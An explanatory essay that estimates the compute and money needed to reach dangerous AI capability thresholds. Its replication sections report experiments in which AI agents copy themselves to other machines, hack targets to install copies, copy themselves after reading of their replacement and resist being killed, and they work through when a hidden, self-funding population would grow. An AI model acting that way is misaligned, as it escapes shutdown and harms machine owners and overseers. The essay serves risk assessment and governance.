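# Which capability threshold counts as dangerous general AI when estimating its minimum cost

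## What a minimum-cost estimate measures

A minimum-cost estimate for dangerous AI gives the least computation or money someone would need to build or run an AI system capable of grave harm. Regulators have the most use for such estimates, because a legal limit on the size of AI training runs helps only if it is below the dangerous level, and the price of reaching that level determines whether a handful of companies or thousands of small groups could do so.

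Published estimates vary widely. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), an essay from an online forum, gives a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC from that year could run human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that would cap AI training. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that nobody knows how much training a dangerous system would take.

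These positions are compatible. The essay is about running a finished system a few years after people have learned how to make one. The drafters are asking what it takes to train one, starting from today's methods. They also have different systems in mind, and the word "dangerous" covers up that difference. It stands in for a capability threshold, meaning the ability an AI system must have before it counts as dangerous, and writers on the subject use four main ones:

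- Autonomous replication: the system can set up working copies of itself without human help and, in the stronger sense, pay for them and keep them running.
- Help to weapons developers: the system raises a person's or group's chance of building a weapon above what their other tools would give them.
- Broad superhuman ability: the system outperforms the best humans across most intellectual work, including new science.
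- Automation of AI research: AI systems do the work of improving AI with little or no human labour.

Each threshold has its own minimum cost, which is the least compute or money someone would need at a given date to build or run a system that meets it.

### FLOP, parameters and tokens

Researchers count computing work in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

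A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them. The training text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model first makes a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about 4 FLOP per parameter more. Adding the two gives the standard rule:

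training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In a European Commission example that fits the rule, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP (reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The rule leaves out some work, mainly the extra operations that long texts require, but the error is small. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count. For models that use only some of their parameters on any one token, the formula counts only the active ones.

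### What 10²⁴ FLOP costs

Training a model with 50 billion parameters on the same 3.3 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁴ FLOP. That number comes up often because MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training above it, and it is a convenient unit for converting compute into hardware. The conversion uses a different formula, FLOP = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation, where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice.

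Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty draft itself, reckon that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years. That is 730 days, or 11,680 chip-days, and it works out at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for every chip. At first sight this looks like a mistake, since 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is the H100's full peak in the usual 16-bit number format and no training run achieves its peak. The drafters are in fact assuming an 8-bit format, in which the chip is about twice as fast, at 50% utilisation. They call these settings "realistic but optimistic". Erben and colleagues, writing in the same year, still describe 16-bit as the public industry standard, and give 20% to 60% as the normal range for utilisation. The choice matters quite a lot:

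| Number format and utilisation | FLOP/s per H100 | Chip-days for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, 50% (the treaty draft) | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 11,700 | 2 years |
| 16-bit, 60% | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | 19,500 | 3.3 years |
| 16-bit, 40% | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 29,200 | 5 years |
| 16-bit, 20% | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 58,500 | 10 years |

Another of the Commission's examples reported in PPC Land falls in the middle of this range. A small model uses 370,000 H100-hours for 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, an average speed of about half the H100's 16-bit peak.

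The MIRI Technical Governance Team estimates that 10²⁴ FLOP costs around $1 million. The treaty draft prices training runs at October 2025 rental rates, again assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, so the estimate is probably optimistic in the same way. With 16-bit training at 40% utilisation, it would rise to about $2.5 million. A developer who could wait longer could instead buy the 16 chips, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and pay for the electricity. Renting a thousand chips would shorten the run to twelve days on the draft's assumptions.

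### Which bill, and who pays it

The costs above are for one successful training run from scratch. Running the finished model is a separate cost, usually a far smaller one. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (chips such as the H100) to train but only a few to run. Memory often sets the minimum number of GPUs needed to run a model. The largest open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take up about one terabyte, so 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each would hold one. Compressing the parameters reduces that number.

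Nobody knows whether future systems will still need so much more computing to train than to run. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* compares two ways of guessing the ratio. A newborn takes about twenty years to become a competent engineer, which uses about 20 times the brain's computing in one year of adult work. Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, arrived at a ratio of several hundred million. If the brain is the better guide, a machine that can run human-level AI could also train it from scratch in a matter of decades, and twenty such machines could do it in a year or so. If language models are the better guide, a low running cost doesn't indicate whether training would be cheap or expensive. Estimates of running cost and training cost therefore can't substitute for each other.

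Adapting an existing model takes little compute compared with training the original. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, at around 1% of the original compute. The highest share they found was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Some adaptation takes far less. Erben and colleagues looked at one step in adapting Llama 3.1 405B into Tülu 405B, in which the developers trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. They calculated that this step used 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute and roughly 15 days on one H100 chip at middling utilisation. It raised the average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2. Whether adaptation gets a model over a threshold depends mostly on how close the model already was. This is why Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any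 model that someone could modify into one.

The minimum cost also depends on how many copies of the system a given kind of harm requires, which can range from one to a whole workforce. A thousand copies of a model that fills 13 chips would take up to 13,000 chips, which is in the range of a training cluster. The number would be somewhat lower in practice, because copies on the same hardware can share one set of parameters. The gaming-PC essay gives the example that, for an AI to survive without people, it would need robots to maintain its hardware, which would be unworkable if each robot took 10,000 high-end GPUs to control.

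Failed experiments are the cost that estimates most often leave out. Erben and colleagues recommend excluding discarded experiments from a model's official training compute, arguing that they advance the field in general rather than that one model. This is reasonable for a regulator comparing models, but it leaves out much of what it costs to reach a new capability. According to the title of an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, so final training runs took less than half.

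The first developer to reach a threshold pays for those experiments. A follower mostly doesn't, and can also use published methods, cleaned data and existing models. In distillation, for instance, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as a way to reach comparable ability with substantially less compute. Under EU guidelines, however, the compute used for the original model counts towards the total for a distilled version, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. That makes sense if the aim is to catch capable models, but it would badly overstate what the follower spent. If the parameters of a dangerous model leak, the follower pays nothing for training and only has to pay to run the model.

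### Trading training for running

Using more compute to answer can also improve a trained model's results without adding to its training compute. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can ask any model for many attempts and keep the best.

Repeated attempts are the easiest case to quantify. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 90% at 45 attempts. A larger and more expensive model might solve it in one. Repeated attempts only help if the model has some chance of success on each attempt and the user can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Telling them apart is easy for a program that runs or crashes and hard for a research idea that takes months to test.

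Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6, so the compute used to train a model could generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter example, that is about ten trillion generated tokens. Forty-five attempts at one problem, at 100,000 tokens each, would generate 4.5 million tokens and use less than a millionth of the training compute.

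The user pays for extra running compute again on every new problem, while the developer pays for training once. Substituting running compute for training is therefore cheap for a group that needs a single success, but expensive for a company that wants thousands of AI researchers working at the higher level all year. This tradeoff affects thresholds defined by one event more than thresholds defined by sustained work. Barnett adds that if reaching a dangerous level this way takes a very large amount of running compute, only big clusters could do it, and those are easier for enforcers to monitor.

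### Two kinds of floor

The floor with known methods is the cost floor using the algorithms, data and models available at a stated date. The floor in principle is the cost floor using the best algorithm anyone could ever find. Better algorithms lower the floor with known methods every year but don't change the floor in principle. Estimates of the yearly reduction in Barnett's sources range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60.

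A known method can need far more computing power than the minimum a task requires. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* gives an example from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. In 2011, a programmer trying to emulate it with perfect fidelity struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, which ran a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, less faithful emulators had played the same games, with a few patches, on 25-megahertz PCs. Someone who knew only the faithful method would have overestimated the computing power needed to play those games by a factor of about a hundred.

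Confusing the two floors makes estimates seem to disagree when they don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, has suggested that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence for an Intel 286, a chip from 1982. MIRI's treaty lets people own unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s. Yudkowsky was guessing at something near the floor in principle, and he thought human researchers might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to running such a program on a home computer from 1995. The treaty's limits assume mid-2025 algorithms and a ban on research into better ones. The gaming-PC estimate falls between the two because it assumes the method has been widely known for three years.

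### What evidence can show

For any threshold, and for any one kind of cost, three quantities stand in a fixed order:

floor in principle ≤ floor with known methods ≤ cost of any system that works

A demonstration gives a value for the quantity on the right, which is an upper bound on both floors. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues place it near the state of the art in August 2025. The training floor for anything it could do was therefore at most 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time, and perhaps much lower. This count excludes DeepSeek's abandoned experiments and the work by others that it built on, so the bound doesn't cover them.

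Human brains also show that human-level intelligence can run on the amount of computing a brain does. This sets an upper limit on the minimum computing needed in principle, but not on the minimum needed with known methods, because nobody knows how to write the brain's program.

Failures are much weaker evidence than successes. Scher and colleagues observe that models at the scale of 10²² FLOP have so far seemed innocuous, but this covers only those models with the prompts and tools people have tried. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a model that fails a test this year may pass it next year without another large run. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also lists poor elicitation among the weaknesses of current testing, meaning that testers often fail to draw out what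 a model can do. A long series of serious attempts by skilled people that all failed should still lower confidence that known methods suffice at that scale, but it is almost no evidence about the theoretical minimum.

Intuition can be badly wrong about how large a program a task needs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in 2018 that a program can play chess far better than any human with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's, though people once took chess for a test of general intelligence. The gaming-PC essay estimates that a superhuman chess network has perhaps fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honey bee has about a billion synapses.

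Extrapolation doesn't yet fill the gap either. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's error at guessing text falls as training compute grows, but they hold for fixed algorithms and data quality. And as the MIRI drafters point out, the error rate means little until someone links it to a real ability.

Proving that a system cannot cost less than some amount requires an argument from physics or information that holds for every possible algorithm. A few such arguments exist. One critic of the claim about the 286 argued that a human-level system must process what it sees in real time, which takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, and that this total exceeds the chip's clock speed. A 286 can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, which is probably too little to hold as much knowledge of the world as a person has. Both arguments seem sound only for a system that must see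 and keep pace with people.

The argument about pixels does not apply to a slow system that works from text. Even where the arguments hold, they rule out a chip from 1982, which does not help determine whether a gaming PC could run dangerous general AI.

A more ambitious argument starts from the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in a discussion on the forecasting site Metaculus, expected evolution to have brought neurons within a couple of orders of magnitude of that limit. The brain's energy use would then imply an enormous number of operations, and an equally able machine would presumably need a similar number. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that much of that energy does no computing at all, because a nerve fibre uses energy in proportion to its length just to carry a signal.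 Taken at face value, the argument implies that the energy in a single spike of a cortical neuron corresponds to millions of FLOP of unavoidable work, which the essay finds incredible. Even if the brain did perform that many operations, it is only one working system, so its total would be an upper bound on the minimum a machine needs.

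## Autonomous replication as the threshold

If a program keeps copying itself to new machines, switching off any one machine doesn't stop it. This is the main reason researchers and governments have treated replication as a sign that AI has become dangerous. Replication is also fairly easy to test. Evaluators ask a model to make a working copy of itself, then check whether the copy is running. Some small models pass, so the minimum cost of the ability tested is no more than those models cost. But the tests cover only part of what people mean by replication, and the cheapest part is probably the least dangerous.

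### Three grades of replication

The easiest grade of replication is copying to a second machine that the system can already access. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) count a copy only if the AI system made it without human help, it has the same functions as the original, and it runs separately, so that it keeps working after someone turns off the original.

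Break-in replication is harder because the system has to gain control of a second machine, rather than being given one, before it can install itself there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Palisade Research, an AI safety group.

Self-sustaining replication means a population of copies that grows and covers its own costs. Pan and colleagues list the steps that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, set out in 2023: the system earns money, buys computing power with it, installs and improves itself on new machines, and changes strategy when one fails. In 2024 METR analysed "rogue replication" and, as Air and colleagues summarise it, treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The definition in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's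 rules for handling dangerous capabilities, also requires illegal activity that adds up to severe harm, so a population that only survived wouldn't meet it. OpenAI sets severe harm at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Whether a system has replicated itself also depends on what counts as its "self". An AI agent consists of a model's parameters, a program that lets the model run commands, and a set of instructions. An agent could copy only the program and the instructions, and each copy could then query a company's model over the internet. That takes almost no hardware, but the company can stop all the copies at once by cutting off access. In both experiments, therefore, a copy counted only if it had a model running on the new machine.

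### Copying to a machine the system can already use

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, connected 32 open-weight models to the same simple agent program and gave each resulting system ten trials. They gave the system login details for a second machine, which had one 80-gigabyte GPU, told it to replicate itself, and provided no further help. The researchers had left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the system had to notice what was missing and install it. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and the others had 40 minutes.

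Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The best results, seven successes in ten, came from Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The smallest model that the paper names as successful is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with 14.8 billion parameters, which succeeded three times. The paper's introduction gives a rate of 10% at 14 billion parameters, which doesn't match that result. The 10% figure may refer to Microsoft's Phi-4, another tested model of almost the same size.

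Ten trials are too few to establish how small a replicator can be. A system that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so some of the 21 systems with no successes could probably replicate. General ability seems to matter as well as size. The success rate correlated with a model's average score on LiveBench, a broad test of language-model skills (correlation 0.69), and no system scoring below about 39 succeeded.

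OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier reported that more capable models failed at replication tasks. Pan and colleagues conclude that those testers hadn't brought out their models' full abilities. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed. The Fudan systems had working start-up scripts in their own project folder, while one of OpenAI's tasks required the model to write a server that checked users through the Bitcoin network. Copying a well-organised folder is easier, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

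The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-72B in harder cases. In one, the system read a notice that a new version would replace it because the old one might replicate itself. It then copied itself to another server without being told to replicate. But the researchers had told it to keep the system running and preserve its processes during the upgrade, so copying was a fairly natural way to carry out the assignment. In another, they told it to prevent anyone from killing its process, and it kept running when they tried to kill it. They ran that test only once, so there is no success rate.

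### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues gave an agent a single instruction to break into a target machine and install a full copy of the model and its agent program there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered queries.

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, ran on a single A100 chip and succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs (33%) in which it didn't refuse the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of its 36 non-refusing runs (81%), but it installed a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters because it had no access to its own parameters, which Anthropic keeps on its servers. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus breaks into an easy target and sets up another developer's model. To replicate itself, Opus would first have to steal its own parameters and then find machines large enough to run them.

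Including refusals lowers the rates to 27% for Qwen3.6-27B and 72% for Opus 4.6. The higher rates are the relevant ones for a cost floor, at least for open-weight models, because a user can reword the request, as the researchers did, or retrain the model to stop refusing.

Breaking in was often easier than making a working copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two (6%). Opus 4.5, from that November, succeeded in 6 of 37 (16%), and Opus 4.6 reached its 29 of 36 the following February. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored zero. Success rates from different replication studies are barely comparable, because the tasks differ. Qwen2.5-32B achieved 70% at Fudan on a different task from the one Opus 4 faced, which required moving about 119 gigabytes of parameters and setting up the software around them.

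The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It spread to the other three in turn in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy launching the next attack. At the rental prices Air and colleagues quote, the four machines would have cost at most about $27 for that time. This was a single demonstration, so it provides no success rate. In separate runs at each stage, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 19% of the time at the first, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, a chain with one attempt at each stage would get through all three about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001).

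All of these targets were easy. The researchers planted one simple weakness in each machine, set up no defences or monitoring, and gave the agent the target's address and explicit instructions. Every target also had a GPU with enough memory for the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs. But they did no special training and little tuning, so a determined group could probably get higher rates from the same models.

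### What the small replicators cost

Pan and colleagues don't report how much text Qwen2.5-14B trained on. Alibaba announced a training set of up to 18 trillion tokens for the Qwen2.5 family. If the 14B model saw all of it, the 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives

6 × 14.8 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is slightly above the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training, but one model in the Palisade experiment suggests that the limit is not low enough to stop replicators. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B broke in and copied itself in 4 of 31 runs. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them on any one token, and the rule counts only those 3 billion when estimating training compute. The table assumes 18 trillion training tokens for all three models, which is a guess for the two newer ones.

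| Model | What it did | Parameters used per token | Training compute at 18 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plain copying, 3 of 10 trials | 14.8 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Break-in replication, 16 of 48 runs | 27 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Break-in replication, 4 of 31 runs | 3 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

The guess about tokens doesn't have to be very accurate, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would have needed more than 55 trillion training tokens, about three times Qwen2.5's token count, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. So it probably took less compute to train than the smallest Fudan replicator, even though its task was harder. At the $1 million to $2.5 million per 10²⁴ FLOP worked out earlier, 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP costs between $300,000 and $800,000.

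These sums cover one training run each, so a developer starting with nothing would pay more. But all three are general-purpose models, and a developer who wanted only a replicator might spend less. The previous release of the same size, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced no working copies in 25 runs. Better training therefore seems to have been enough to reach the threshold without a larger model, although the samples are small.

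Alibaba has published the parameters, so anyone can use these models and pay only the running cost. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the three models need about 30, 54 and 70 gigabytes, so each fits on one A100 at $1 to $2 an hour. Compression to half a byte per parameter would reduce them to roughly 7, 14 and 18 gigabytes, small enough for a good gaming card. A compressed model can still replicate. Mistral-Large's 123 billion parameters would need 246 gigabytes uncompressed, so the copies that ran on a single 80-gigabyte chip at Fudan must have been compressed, and that system succeeded seven times in ten.

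### Keeping a population alive

Neither experiment tested self-sustaining replication, so no working system sets an upper bound on its cost. The best evidence comes from tests of the separate skills it requires.

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, divides replication into obtaining the model's parameters, installing them on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and keeping access while evading human control. It has 20 groups of tasks. The best of seven leading models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 groups, and on 9 when the testers used the hardest versions. This measure is lenient because a model with a 7% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass. All the models failed the identity checks that banks and other financial services use. They also had trouble with realistic protections on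 model parameters and with setting up copies that would last.

Scores have risen quickly. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a subset of 11 task groups, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60%. They did best on simplified versions of getting money and computing power, and worst on installing copies and keeping them running. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Opus 4.6 came out later, so the finding about installing copies may already be out of date. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, scores replication and persistence on separate scales. Eight models completed 26 of 40 model–task pairs, but none got past level 2 on either scale.

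The skill tests don't show whether a population would grow. For copies that spread by breaking in, the condition is simple. Suppose each copy makes n attempts before someone shuts it down, and each attempt produces a working copy with probability p. The population grows if

n × p > 1

At Qwen3.6-27B's test success rate of one in three, a copy needs more than three attempts, and at 6% it needs 17. An attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, which would leave time for at least 240 attempts. Real servers don't resemble the test machines; if they did, the copies would spread very fast. With few suitable machines to attack, p may be close to zero.

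A population that rents its hardware has to earn the rent. An A100 at $1 to $2 an hour costs $24 to $48 a day, or about $9,000 to $17,500 a year, and each copy must earn more than that after its other expenses. Legal work probably wouldn't leave much profit, because people could rent the same chips, run the same model and compete for any job that paid more than the rent. They would also have bank accounts and no need to hide. Crime might pay better, but it makes detection more likely. The minimum cost for this grade therefore depends on how capable a model must be to make money while staying hidden, and nobody has a good estimate of the training compute for that.

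### Red line or minor nuisance

Several prominent statements, some of them collected by Pan and colleagues, treat replication as a line that AI should not cross. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other researchers declared that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and help. Ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul listed replication without human permission among the abilities that could help AI evade oversight and so pose severe risks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, would forbid even unsuccessful attempts, because an attempt shows unacceptable intent and is fairly easy to detect.

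METR argues that an AI system with aims its developers didn't intend can do only limited harm while people can catch it and turn it off. The ability to replicate raises that limit by making the system harder to shut down. Replication therefore matters even if copying does no damage by itself, but how much it raises the limit depends on what the system can do once nobody can turn it off.

Sceptics argue that a copy can do only what the original could do, so running a weak model on a thousand machines doesn't make it brilliant. The AI Security Institute describes outcomes ranging from a "minor annoyance", such as a stubborn spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, and Barnett remarks that some replicators would be harmless. Rogue copies could also be hard to eliminate without being able to take over. They might persist the way computer viruses do, while people kept control of nearly all the hardware.

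OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer to the sceptics' view. OpenAI's 2023 framework put a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" at its highest risk level. In April 2025 OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks before each release to a list of research topics, saying that its account of how replication would cause severe harm wasn't mature enough. It may move replication back if that changes. Anthropic at first included replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Air and colleagues report that the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024, which didn't by itself require those safeguards, and removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026.

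*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the OpenAI change, argues that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is doomed, particularly for autonomous systems. The change may also leave a gap for a model that spreads only through badly protected machines. OpenAI's definition excludes harm that relies on capabilities it tracks elsewhere, such as hacking, but its lower threshold for hacking concerns attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the automated discovery of useful weaknesses. Such a model might be too weak a hacker for the cybersecurity rules to apply, and replication no longer has a threshold that could cover it.

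### What a low floor shows about danger

The minimum cost of an AI system that can merely copy itself is low enough that small groups reached it long ago. Qwen2.5-14B, which has this ability, has been free to download since September 2024. If the ability were enough to make an AI system dangerous, anyone with a decent computer could already get dangerous AI, and limits on future training could not change that.

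Plain copying is probably the wrong place for the threshold. Anyone can already run a thousand copies of Qwen3.6-27B by renting a thousand A100s for $1,000 to $2,000 an hour. If the model spread to a thousand machines by itself, the copies would be no more capable than the rented ones. But somebody else would be paying for the hardware, which is useful to a criminal, and no customer could shut the copies down by ending the rental. That second difference matters to everyone else, in proportion to what the model can do.

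One reason to worry about weak replicators remains, which is that a population doesn't have to keep the model it started with. Opus 4.6 has installed a different company's model on a machine it had taken over, and in some runs it downloaded the parameters from a public website without any suggestion from the researchers. A population of mediocre agents that survived for a year could replace its parameters with better ones as developers released them, and people would then face a more capable system that was already out of their control. But the copies would have to keep finding or paying for hardware for that whole year while people tried to remove them, which is much harder than copying a folder to an open machine.

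## Help to weapons developers as the threshold

An AI system can be dangerous without acting on its own. It is enough that it helps someone build a weapon they would otherwise have failed to build. Researchers call this help uplift. People who want weapons already have textbooks, search engines and older AI models, so uplift counts only what the system adds:

uplift = chance of success with the AI system − chance of success with the best other tools

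Both chances are for a specified actor, weapon and stage of the work. Changing any of these changes the answer, sometimes enough to move the same model across the threshold.

### One model, several answers

The table uses invented numbers for a single model and three groups attempting the same piece of work.

| Who is working | Success without the model | Success with it | Uplift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
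| Novice | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 6 |
| Small expert team | 40% | 48% | 8 points | 1.2 |
| State laboratory | 95% | 96% | 1 point | 1.01 |

If "dangerous" means raising the chance of success by at least three percentage points, the model is dangerous when used by the novice or the expert team, but not by the state laboratory, which needed little help. If it means at least doubling that chance, the model is dangerous only when the novice uses it. A model that gives a state laboratory three points might have to be far more capable, and cost far more to train, than one that does the same for a novice. This threshold therefore has a separate minimum cost for each combination of actor, weapon and stage.

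The size of each group matters too. On these figures, if each member tried once, the model would add 50 successes among a thousand novices and 0.1 among ten state laboratories.

It matters which stage a model helps with, because a project succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance at each of the first two stages of a project and a 4% chance at the third, for an overall chance of 1%. A model that made the first two stages certain would raise the overall chance to 4%, while one that only improved the third stage to 50% would raise it to 12.5%. A model can therefore score well on tests of the easier stages but provide little uplift on the whole project.

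Uplift also depends on which other tools the new model is compared with. Say the novice's chance is 1% with the tools of 2023, 5% with a free open-weight model released since, and 6% with a new model. The new model's uplift is five points over the 2023 tools and one point over the current ones. The one-point figure better reflects what releasing the new model would change. For a cost floor, though, a fixed baseline makes more sense, because a moving one would raise the floor whenever somebody released a capable free model, even though nobody would be safer.

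### The companies' levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. Anthropic's reports on its models call these CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. These are the definitions for biology and chemistry, with OpenAI's taken from the April 2025 version of its framework:

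| Level | Who gets the help | What it lets them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None stated |
| CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities | Develop and use new weapons, a job that would otherwise take one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
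| High | Novices with a basic background in the field | Create known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Critical | An expert, or nobody at all | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the AI do the whole job through connected equipment | None stated |

For CB-2, the new weapon must also be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI won't release a model at its High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development.

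CB-1 and High are similar, since both describe a novice and a known weapon. The danger at that level comes mostly from the number of people who could get such help. In a 2025 note on its policy, Anthropic said it was worried about many people getting access to an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a general method of bypassing the safeguards than through theft of the model.

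A trained scientist working alone on a known weapon fits neither of Anthropic's descriptions, because that person is neither a novice nor a well-funded team developing a new weapon. Such cases may not be rare. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that in 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

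The upper threshold has also moved. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced one for models that could substantially help weapons programmes in moderately resourced states. A later version covered AI that could "significantly help" those developing new weapons. In May 2026 the company changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. Anthropic said it wanted to track the threat it was worried about more closely, and substitution is at least a more definite test than significant help. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors but did not reach CB-2. Under the old wording it probably would have, so the new wording raised the minimum cost of a model that counts as helping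 to develop new weapons.

### Findings and precautions

A developer may place a model at one of these levels because it found that the model has the ability, or only because it could not rule the ability out. Only the first case gives an upper bound on the minimum cost.

Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025) explains that the company couldn't rule out the relevant uplift, so as a precaution it applied the safeguards that now go with CB-1. It seems to have done something similar with Mythos 5 a year later. Anthropic treated that model as CB-1 but found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use it in this way, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic judged that its successor, Mythos 5.1, does have CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, and described this judgement as somewhat uncertain.

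By October 2026 the lower level also applied to small models. Anthropic treats Claude Haiku 5.5 as CB-1, though its Transparency Hub (2026), which summarises the company's tests, describes the model as a small, fast one for jobs such as summarising documents. There is less evidence than for the large models, because Anthropic used only automated tests, without human experts or participants. On four of those tests, Haiku 5.5 scored below Opus 5 but about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, a larger model from the previous generation.

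OpenAI said in June 2025 that it expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High in biology (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use, and classed it as High. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model correctly answered 78.3% of the questions on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. The score rises to 85% if each refusal counts as correct. OpenAI makes this adjustment to allow for ability that safety training may hide. The company's guide mark for High is 80%, and the model's adjusted scores passed it on three of four tests. OpenAI cautions that these tests measure particular abilities and don't fully examine whether a model could cause biological harm.

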